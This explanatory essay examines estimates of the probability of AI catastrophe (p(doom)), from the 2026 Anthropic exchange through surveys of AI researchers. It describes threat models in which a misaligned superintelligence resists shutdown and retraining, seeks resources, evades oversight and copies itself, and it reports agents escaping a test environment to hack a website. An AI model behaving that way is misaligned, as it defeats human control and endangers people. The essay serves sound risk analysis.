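# Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, and whether a moderate estimate is a coherent position

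## What a probability of AI catastrophe is

A probability of AI catastrophe is a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. It is informally called p(doom), for "probability of doom". Recorded estimates range from zero to almost 100%, and many AI researchers give figures in between, often between 5% and 50%. For most of its history, the term was used among those researchers and the online communities around them. The general public learned of it in September 2026, after an exchange between two colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

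On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model. He wrote on X, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He also wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Coxon told a reporter for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, and so had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value.

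Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the same day. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. In a follow-up quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he said he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

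Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, which is compatible with a chance of one in a thousand or nine in ten. Hubinger gave only a lower bound, "above 10%", which is compatible with 11% or 60%. Their deadlines also differ, since Coxon's "the end of the decade" means around 2030 and Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, treated the two deadlines as the same and told readers that Hubinger had meant 2030. Hubinger was also giving a personal estimate, not a company forecast, as The Next Web pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

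A 10% estimate leaves open what the person giving it means and what that person should do. Coxon left the industry, urged other researchers to call for different conditions, and suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. Hubinger stayed in his job. The journalist Emily Forlini complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) that Coxon had told the public almost nothing about what to do. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, interpreted the estimate as a threat because it came from people who build the technology.

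### The worry behind the number

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding outputs that people or other programs judge to be good, so whatever aims a system ends up with come from training and are not written out line by line. Checking the result takes someone who can tell good behaviour from bad. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, warned in 2023 that humans will not be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves (quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). If a superintelligence came out of training with aims that differ from what people want, it would have reason to resist shutdown and retraining, which would keep it from achieving those aims, and to seek resources, which help with nearly any aim. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us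 all*, lists what such a system might do: evade oversight, copy itself, attack infrastructure, or develop biological or chemical weapons. People might die because they were in its way, or survive with no further say in what happens. Sceptics dispute every step of this argument. Many people who give a probability of catastrophe also include the chance that humans deliberately use very powerful AI as a weapon. Both worries are mostly about systems that do not exist yet, and Scribner cites the *2026 International AI Safety Report* for the finding that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

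### Credence, frequency and chance

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. People also use "probability" to mean other things, and much of the disagreement over p(doom) comes from confusing these meanings.

A frequency is the share of cases in which something happened, such as the share of a year's flights that crashed. A physical chance is a property of a process in the world. An atom of radium-226 has a one-half chance of decaying within about 1,600 years, whatever anyone believes about it. A credence is a person's degree of belief, and it depends on what that person knows. The three often match, so the differences are easy to miss, but a tossed coin shows how chance and credence can differ. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the outcome is settled and no physical chance remains, but a person who has not looked is still right to hold a credence of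 one half.

AISafety.info's entry *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of a sports match between two teams that have never met, so there are no past results between them to count. A spectator may still think team A has a 20% chance of winning, and would then be willing to bet against it at 4 to 1. A credence of *p* corresponds to odds of *p* to 1 − *p*, or to a fair price of *p* dollars for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens, so at 10% the ticket is worth ten cents.

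Someone with a 10% credence in AI catastrophe is exactly as confident that it will happen as they are of blindly drawing a red ball from an urn that holds ten red balls and ninety others. This comparison works better than a bet, because nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that humans will go extinct. Hubinger is somewhat more confident of human extinction by 2036 than of drawing a red ball from that urn.

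A credence of 10% can reflect uncertainty about a fact that is already settled, not only a one-in-ten chance built into some process in the world. How hard it is to align a superintelligence may already be settled by how such systems learn, just as a coin hidden under a hand has already landed. One researcher might be 10% sure that the problem is hopeless in the time available and 90% sure that developers will manage it, which gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Another might think that the problem is moderately hard and that any serious attempt at it runs a one-in-ten risk of disaster. Both would answer "10%", but if they learned tomorrow how hard alignment is, the first researcher's estimate would move to nearly 0% or nearly 100%, while the second's would barely change.

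Several writers immediately objected to Hubinger's number. Shendruk thought that it sounded scientific and lent authority to a wild claim. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that most people take such a figure from someone like Hubinger for an expert estimate, although nobody has ever observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Scribner reports that even Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who gives his own p(doom), told CNN in August 2026 that people who estimate such probabilities are making "a wild guess". These objections are correct, and they count heavily against reading 10% as a frequency, since humanity has never gone extinct. The AISafety.info entry concedes that, although one can widen the class to all species or to all causes of mass death, there are good reasons to distrust the resulting base rates,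 and that the same person's number may drift from week to week with no new information. So 10% is a rough figure, and a listener is entitled to ask what it is based on.

People would not necessarily do better to use words instead of numbers. Someone who gives no number still has the belief, and ordinary language hides how strong it is. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), she said she was an optimist. Asked whether that meant 0%, she said it was more like 15%.

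Another reply to the alarm is that insiders and outsiders understand the number differently. Axios suggested in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears it as it would hear Boeing's head of safety announce, before take-off, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. That psychological difference is real, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Passengers would still have good reason to stay on the ground if Boeing's head of safety had no crash data and put the risk at 10% only because the design was so new. Testing could, however, greatly lower an estimate that rests on ignorance, though it could also raise it.

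### Zero, one, and the range between

A credence of 0 in AI catastrophe would commit a person to treating it as impossible, and so to risking any amount to win a penny by betting against it. A credence of 1 would commit a person to an equally foolish bet that it will happen. A more serious problem is that neither credence can ever change. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Someone at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, so evidence nine times more probable if catastrophe is coming raises the odds to 9 to 9, a credence of 50%. Someone at 0 stays there however strong the evidence is, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

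A credence of zero requires certainty either that nobody will ever build a superintelligence or that one would do no lasting harm. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a deliberately minimal argument against this. It argues that no barrier in principle rules the technology out, that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. This justifies a credence above zero, but a figure as high as 10% needs further argument, since a 1% chance of superintelligence and an even chance of surviving it give only a 0.5% chance of catastrophe over those five years. Certainty of doom is no easier to defend, because it requires ruling out any chance that treaties, technical success or luck would prevent it.

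Hardly anyone goes to either extreme. The investor Marc Andreessen has said 0%, but Yann LeCun, perhaps the best-known sceptic, says only that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. At the other end, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Yudkowsky, whose book is titled If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, does not go that far. Hinton put Yudkowsky's estimate at 99.999%, but the book's website corrects him and calls that "an insane degree of confidence". That figure means odds of 99,999 to 1, and each further nine requires evidence ten times as strong.

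People who say "zero" usually mean something like "too small to bother with". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he thinks AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are well worth debating. He expects AI that works on AI development to keep running into the limits of the models and of the organisations that build them, so that progress never escapes the control of the people in charge. His estimate is very low because of this argument, and it could rise if the argument failed.

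The estimates between the extremes most need explaining. A credence in AI catastrophe is intermediate, or moderate, if it is too high to ignore but well short of certainty, which here means from about 5% to about 50%. Someone above the upper limit thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. The lower limit is chosen for convenience and does not imply that a 3% chance would be tolerable. According to the If Anyone Builds It site, even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI. Hubinger's floor of 10% is within the moderate range, though his actual credence might be above 50%.

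The range is also wider than it looks. Its ends, 5% and 50%, correspond to odds of 1 to 19 and 1 to 1, so moving from the bottom to the top would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. The same evidence would move someone from 50% to 95%. Two people with moderate estimates may therefore disagree as much as someone who is undecided and someone who is nearly sure. "Moderate" refers only to a place on the scale from 0 to 1. Most people outside the field would not call such a view moderate, and Lambert counts "moderate probabilities of mass extinction" among the most extreme views of AI risk.

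### From a forum comment to the general press

The programmer Tim Tyler, a sceptic, made the earliest known use of "p(doom)" in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the long-term risks of AI. He wondered why others so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suspected that predicting the end of the world was a good way to get attention.

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, did not coin the term p(doom), though many people assume he did, and he dislikes it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post, reproduces his complaint that he спent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates at parties for when advanced AI would arrive, and that they then invented p(doom) and traded that instead. He thought people now used the number like an astrological sign. Another forum member replied that Yudkowsky had brought this on himself with "Death with Dignity",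 an April 2022 post that discussed humanity's chances in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about fighting to change those odds and never gave an absolute figure. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* suggests that the cause may be more general, a culture of putting probabilities on things.

Newspapers began using the term "p(doom)" in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two leading AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn about AI's dangers. In January 2024, Isaac King argued in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that people who wanted to reduce the risk should stop using the term, because nobody could tell which event a speaker meant.

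Coxon's resignation then brought it to a far larger audience. His post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon was far from the first to give such a warning. Explanations for the post's reach mostly concern its timing. Forlini pointed to the summer's news that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face, and to public worry about jobs and data centres. Lambert added OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in mathematics, which had persuaded more people outside the industry that AI was worth their attention.

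By 22 October, the term was "suddenly mainstream", according to the economist Tim Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*. He also asked whether people were making up a number to save themselves the trouble of thinking. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explained in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He began by specifying that he meant extinction caused by AI.

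## Which catastrophe, by when, and on what condition

Gowers had to specify what he meant because a bare percentage doesn't identify the event, the deadline or the condition. A speaker may mean human extinction, an AI takeover that most people survive, or any permanent loss of humanity's potential. The deadline may be 2030, the end of the century, or ten years after some technical milestone. The estimate may be conditional on somebody building superintelligence or on nobody trying to prevent a disaster, or it may allow for everything the speaker expects to happen. Changing any one of these can more than double an honest person's answer.

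### The event

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but civilisation eventually recovers, and existential if recovery is impossible. They count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential. Under these definitions, a permanent handover of power to machines would be existential even if it were peaceful, but a pandemic that killed three billion people would not be if the survivors could rebuild.

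An estimate of one catastrophe can easily be mistaken for an estimate of another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at 10–25%. In a Clearer Thinking interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares recalled Amodei's view as something like a 5–25% chance "of killing us all". Soares may have had a different remark in mind, but things could go catastrophically wrong for civilisation without everyone dying.

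The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published an unusually careful breakdown of his estimates in 2023, after people misread figures he had given on a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| – systems that humans build | 15% |
| – smarter systems that those systems build later | 7% |
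| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano could have honestly given his p(doom) as 11%, 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%. The largest figure adds together takeover (22%), mass death without takeover (9%) and other ways of ruining the future (15%), such as a permanent dystopia or unwise, irreversible commitments. None of the figures is an estimate of extinction, because when he wrote of "most humans" dying, he meant more than half. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and neither share human values nor care much about helping people. Humans might survive a takeover, and he allowed that the result might not be terrible.

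Christiano told readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. The gap between his 20% and 22% is therefore not meaningful, but the gap between 22% and 46% is more reliable, because the damaged future includes takeover and so can't be less likely than it. A list that gives one number per person leaves all of this out. In March 2023, SSC Podcast (2023), an audio edition of Scott Alexander's blog, gave such a list, with Christiano at 10–20% beside Holden Karnofsky at 50% "on a somewhat related question".

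An estimate may also cover only one cause of catastrophe. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a p(doom) of 2.6%, but that covered only misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. He gave about an 8% chance that AI would be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. A reader estimating the overall risk of disaster from AI needs both numbers, though one may be enough for choosing a research topic.

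### The deadline

Christiano's 20% covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives, so it becomes a forecast for a particular date only when combined with an estimate of when that arrival will be. Two people could both accept the 20% while one expected powerful AI in 2028 and the other in 2090. Hubinger's estimate is for "within the next decade", so it already includes the chance that no superintelligence will exist by 2036. If he thought that chance was large, his estimate of the danger once one exists would have to be well above 10%.

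Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a probability of about 12% for doom at any time and at least 9% for extinction by 2050 on the podcast Doom Debates. Extinction by 2050 therefore makes up at least three-quarters of his total. Someone else could agree with him about 2050 and still give 60% for doom at any time, if they expect humanity to lose control slowly, later, or without dying out.

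Some estimates have no deadline, and readers may not notice. The 2.6% estimate from Bentham's Bulldog relied partly on a 90% chance that humanity builds superintelligence. Max Harms, who works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, wrote a reply titled *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He could not tell what period the 90% covered, so he asked, and learned that it meant any time until the very distant future. The 8% estimate for other AI disasters, given beside the 2.6% in the original review, covers only "the near future".

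One also cannot safely convert a figure from one period to another. A steady risk of 1% a year comes to 9.6% over ten years and 63% over a century, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Harms uses that calculation as a warning, because someone who fills in "99% safe" for 2093 out of habit has not learned anything about 2093. The risk from AI is also unlikely to be steady. On most accounts it is concentrated in the years around the first superintelligence, and a civilisation that survived them might face much less danger.

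### The condition

An all-things-considered estimate allows for everything, including the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. A conditional estimate takes some further fact as given. If the catastrophe in question can happen only after somebody builds superintelligence, the two are related by

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe given built).

Suppose Person A thinks there is a 20% chance that anybody builds superintelligence, and a 95% chance of catastrophe if somebody does. Person B thinks the chances are 95% and 20%. Both will report a p(doom) of 19% (0.20 × 0.95). If they learned tomorrow that a company was certain to finish a superintelligence next year, A's estimate would rise to 95%, but B's would rise only to 20%.

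A and B should also favor different measures. A campaign that makes it five percentage points less likely that anyone builds superintelligence lowers A's overall risk by 4.75 points and B's by only one. Research that makes a finished superintelligence five points less likely to cause a catastrophe lowers A's risk by one point and B's by 4.75. A complete and permanent ban would remove all 19 points for both of them. But A would think it gave up only a 1% chance of a superintelligence that turned out well, while B would think it gave up a 76% chance.

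Yudkowsky dislikes the term "p(doom)" partly because people who report the same number may have completely different pictures of what is going on. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his complaint and suggests that people give at least two numbers, one for the probability of catastrophe if superintelligence is built soon with present techniques and one for the probability all things considered. A commenter objected that developers will use whatever techniques exist by then, so the first number may greatly exaggerate the danger, and that listeners will take it for a forecast anyway. Both objections are fair, but listeners already make that mistake with single numbers, and stating the condition gives them a chance to notice it.

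Many people have a different condition in mind, that nobody does anything about the problem. Christiano's estimate of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build took into account people doing their best to prevent one. He thought the figure would be more like 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, and perhaps 80–90% for an eventual takeover if people continued to make no effort indefinitely. He also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption, partly because it is hard to say where a company's voluntary precautions end and policy begins.

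The 2.6% estimate from Bentham's Bulldog depends heavily on people intervening. He multiplied the probabilities of several stages, a method with its own pitfalls. He included a 10% chance that humanity never builds superintelligence, perhaps because of a global ban, and a 60% chance that people would shut down a misaligned AI after an alarming near miss. Without those two factors, his estimate would be 7.2%.

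### "If anyone builds it"

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim, and the full version in the book has a narrower condition. As reproduced in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review if anyone builds it everyone dies*, the full claim is that if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. This is not a prediction that anyone will build one. Person A comes close to accepting the claim and has a p(doom) of 19%.

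Some readers miss the condition. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, says Yudkowsky and Soares think AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone. Their thesis is only that such machines would kill everyone if built. Soares told Clearer Thinking that humanity can still stop, since AI training needs specialised chips and vast data centres that governments could monitor. The mistake is understandable, because when Soares was asked whether he feared that AI would kill him and everyone he loves, he said, "I expect it to." A treaty that held would prove that forecast wrong without refuting the thesis.

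Harms describes the view at MIRI as conditional doom with conditional hope. He thinks it is a bad mistake to say "we might stop, so my p(doom) is low". A chance of stopping does lower the probability of doom, and Person A relies on this. But someone who expects a ban because superintelligence would be deadly agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger, and a low number makes it look as if they disagree.

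Critics have argued more about the book's degree of certainty. Bentham's Bulldog took the thesis to be that death is "approximately a guarantee", about as obvious as a human losing at chess to the program Stockfish, and objected that the arguments did not support so strong a claim. A reviewer for Lawfare called the thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The reviewer thought the book had settled none of these questions.

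Harms replied that this misunderstands the book's purpose. He says the book makes a claim about AI, "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", and does not argue that readers should be more than 90% confident in that claim. Someone can say "it will rain tomorrow" on thin evidence and be right. Harms also thinks a newcomer who finished this short, popular book as pessimistic as its authors would be making a mistake, because their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding any.

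He is right that a claim can be true when the case for it is incomplete, but the book also presents its claim as easy to predict. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* reports that the introduction separates "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls". Nobody can predict which lottery numbers will come up, but it is easy to predict that a person who buys one ticket will not win. Harms himself notes that the book classes its title thesis as an easy call, and he guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of something close to it, although Yudkowsky does not endorse any figure. Readers may reasonably ask what makes the call easy. One commenter on Harms's reply had hoped the book would explain this, but said he still did not know why Yudkowsky was so much surer than Christiano.

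Another commenter argued that if an idea's leading advocates write a whole book and the evidence still looks weak, that is a reason to believe the idea less. Bayes' rule supports this to the extent that we would expect better evidence if the idea were true. Harms accepted the principle but thought it mattered little here, because he would not expect easy proof of this danger in advance even if the danger were real.

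Harms also argued that the low estimate was itself overconfident, because a 2.6% chance of disaster implies a 97.4% chance that misaligned AI does not kill or disempower everyone, which is more confident than the average expert. A commenter answered that people usually judge confidence against a starting point. For example, giving an obscure blogger a 55% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election would be wildly overconfident, even though 55% is close to the middle of the scale. So the two sides disagreed partly about which outcome needs special evidence.

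The policy that Yudkowsky and Soares want does not depend on near-certainty of extinction. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* restates their book's title with the word "probably" added and still concludes that nobody should build superintelligence until the risk is very low. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, quote the book's thesis and then ask what governments should do if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%, a figure they draw from collections of expert opinion. They call for an international halt in either case. The 10% figure concerns future AI advances in general, and the surveys behind it vary in their wording, so it should not be read as the experts' estimate of whether the book's thesis is true.

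### Estimates that change what they estimate

An all-things-considered estimate includes a forecast of what people will do about the danger, and what they do depends partly on the estimates they hear. Suppose the risk is 40% without a treaty and 5% with one, and governments will sign if and only if a forecaster they trust publishes a figure of at least 20%. Publishing 20% or more would lower the risk to 5%, and publishing anything less would leave it at 40%, so no figure the forecaster could publish would be correct.

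A correct figure does exist if governments respond gradually. If the chance of a treaty is twice the published figure *p*, up to a maximum of 100%, the risk is 0.40 − 0.35 × 2*p*, or 0.40 − 0.70*p*, which equals *p* at about 24%. A forecaster who publishes 24% will be right, but that number depends both on how dangerous AI is and on how readily governments respond to forecasts. Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. A president who announces that rival countries will never slow down gives those countries a reason to keep going.

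Some philosophers make a more basic objection, that people cannot rationally have a credence about something their own choice will decide. The slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction", and its best-known defenders are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi imagines an official who must either sign a treaty or refuse, and who prefers to sign. Someone offers the official a ticket that pays $100 if the official signs. The official can buy the ticket and then sign, so any price below $100 brings a sure profit, and the fair price is the full $100. If fair prices reveal credences, the official is certain of signing. But a person who is certain of signing no longer regards refusing as a real possibility, and so has nothing left to decide. Levi concludes that people should not have credences about the options they are still weighing. He claims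 that such credences are useless to the person deciding, not that they are contradictory.

Rabinowicz had already challenged this argument in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002). He said that an official's willingness to buy the ticket and sign does not show what the ticket alone is worth to the official, and that an official with any doubt about going through with it might well hesitate at $100. Levi answered that an official with such doubts has stopped deliberating and begun to predict, as a bystander would. Philosophers still disagree about the thesis. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects the main arguments for it and suggests several uses for credences about one's own options. A reply, *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), concedes that he is right about some of the arguments but maintains that he overlooked the most plausible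 version of the view.

Even if Levi is right, his argument affects few of the people who give a p(doom). Hubinger does not decide on his own whether humanity builds superintelligence, so he can forecast what governments will do much as he would forecast anything else he does not control. The objection is stronger for a president, the head of a frontier developer, or a group making a decision together. For example, a parliament debating a ban on superintelligence learns little from an estimate that already includes the probability that it will pass the ban.

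The parliament needs one estimate of the risk if it passes the ban and another if it does not. Levi's argument doesn't rule out either estimate, since it applies only to unconditional credences about one's own options. Publishing the estimates doesn't change them either. In the treaty example, they are 5% and 40% whatever the forecaster says. Yudkowsky also argued for conditional estimates ("you want action-conditional doom"), but he would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Commenters asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or zero, so his question seems to need a probability too.

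Conditional estimates can also be ambiguous about whether the condition is treated as evidence or as an action. News that governments had signed a treaty would suggest that something had frightened them, perhaps an AI system far more dangerous than anyone expected, so the risk given that news might be higher than it is today. A government deciding whether to sign instead needs to know how much its signature would lower the risk in the world as it now stands.

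## What surveys, forecasters and individual researchers say

Few recorded estimates give separate probabilities for different policies, as a government would need. Most come from surveys that ask about "future AI advances" and leave respondents to guess what governments and companies will do. Respondents to such questions have included thousands of machine-learning researchers, leaders of AI safety organisations, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the audience of a book talk. These groups' median estimates range from below 1% to 70%.

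### The survey of 2,778 AI authors

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the third survey, in October 2023, it invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and offered them $50 each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

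| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The median shows what a typical AI researcher thinks, while the mean is the estimate a reader would reach by giving every researcher's answer equal weight. So "researchers say one in twenty" and "researchers say one in six" can both be fair reports of the first row.

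The median in the second row, for a catastrophe from losing control of AI, is twice the median for a catastrophe from AI advances in general. This is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random samples of the same population should not differ in this direction. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. People also favour round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%, and the two means differ by only about three points. Adding a deadline of 100 years did not change the median.

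AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least 5% to the worst outcome. Across all four questions, the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%. A moderate estimate was therefore common among AI researchers in 2023, often alongside an expectation that AI would probably turn out well.

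These answers are now three years old, and the respondents expected slower progress than has happened. As a group, they thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result within three years. The median probability of extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, so it did not change after the release of ChatGPT, but this doesn't show how the same researchers would answer today. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025, Grace (2025) described its results as "coming soon" in *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys' methods.

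### Objections to the survey

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond than others. Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people usually get a response rate of about 10%, and that a comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. AI Impacts therefore did no worse than others, but its sample could still be biased.

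Grace's evidence about who answered the survey is more persuasive. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, a group that should include nearly everyone who works on AI safety. Even if all of them had given high answers and were removed, the new median would be about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which she reports is also 5%. The median among respondents who had barely thought about the subject was 5% too.

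This is a better defense of the median than of the mean. Suppose that a tenth of the respondents took part only because they were worried, and that their estimates averaged 60%. Removing them would cut the mean from 16.2% to about 11%. Nobody has shown that the sample contains such a group, but a small one could raise the mean with little or no effect on the median. Some of the known bias lowers the estimates instead. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher estimates.

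Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part because of them, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and he objected that some required respondents to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything. The question about five outcomes does require this, but the three questions in the table do not, and their medians are no lower. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions involved speculating about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should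 ask them.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the AI Impacts survey had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore survey emails, as she had. The answers barely changed when AI Impacts expanded the survey from two venues to six, but all six are technical, so this does not address her first point.

Dietterich also doubted that many respondents had done a careful risk analysis before giving a number, and the survey contains some evidence for this. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks better than humans by 2047, but those asked about all occupations gave the same chance by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

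Other researchers found that wording had a much larger effect on estimates of extinction risk. They told one group of college graduates the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had given a percentage. If wording affects AI researchers' answers as much, their 5% estimate might be very weak evidence about the actual risk.

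Grace doubts that respondents who answered 5% meant a far smaller number. Someone whose real guess is one in a million might round it to 0% or 1%, but probably wouldn't write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if the people at 5% meant something tiny while those at 10% meant what they wrote. She adds that respondents who had thought most about the subject, and so had the most opportunity to compare it with other risks, gave somewhat higher answers. This is a good argument against a very large error, but a weaker one against a smaller error, in which a person who would say 1% after some reflection writes 5% because it is a familiar way to say "unlikely".

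Grace concedes that the survey cannot show how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. The questions combine extinction with disempowerment, and respondents' written comments suggest that many had something other than extinction in mind. Newspapers nevertheless reported in January 2024 that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

### People who know the arguments

People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The question did not mention AI, so these figures also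 cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics and any other cause. One respondent put extinction below 10%, but thought there was a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power in a future that might not be bad.

The summit's median is five times the AI authors' median, but people attend such a meeting because they already think the risk is worth devoting a career to. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Thinking more may have raised their estimates, or they may have thought more because they were worried. Either way, 9% is well below the summit's 25%, so some of the remaining gap probably comes from who chooses to work in the field, and some from the later date and the broader question.

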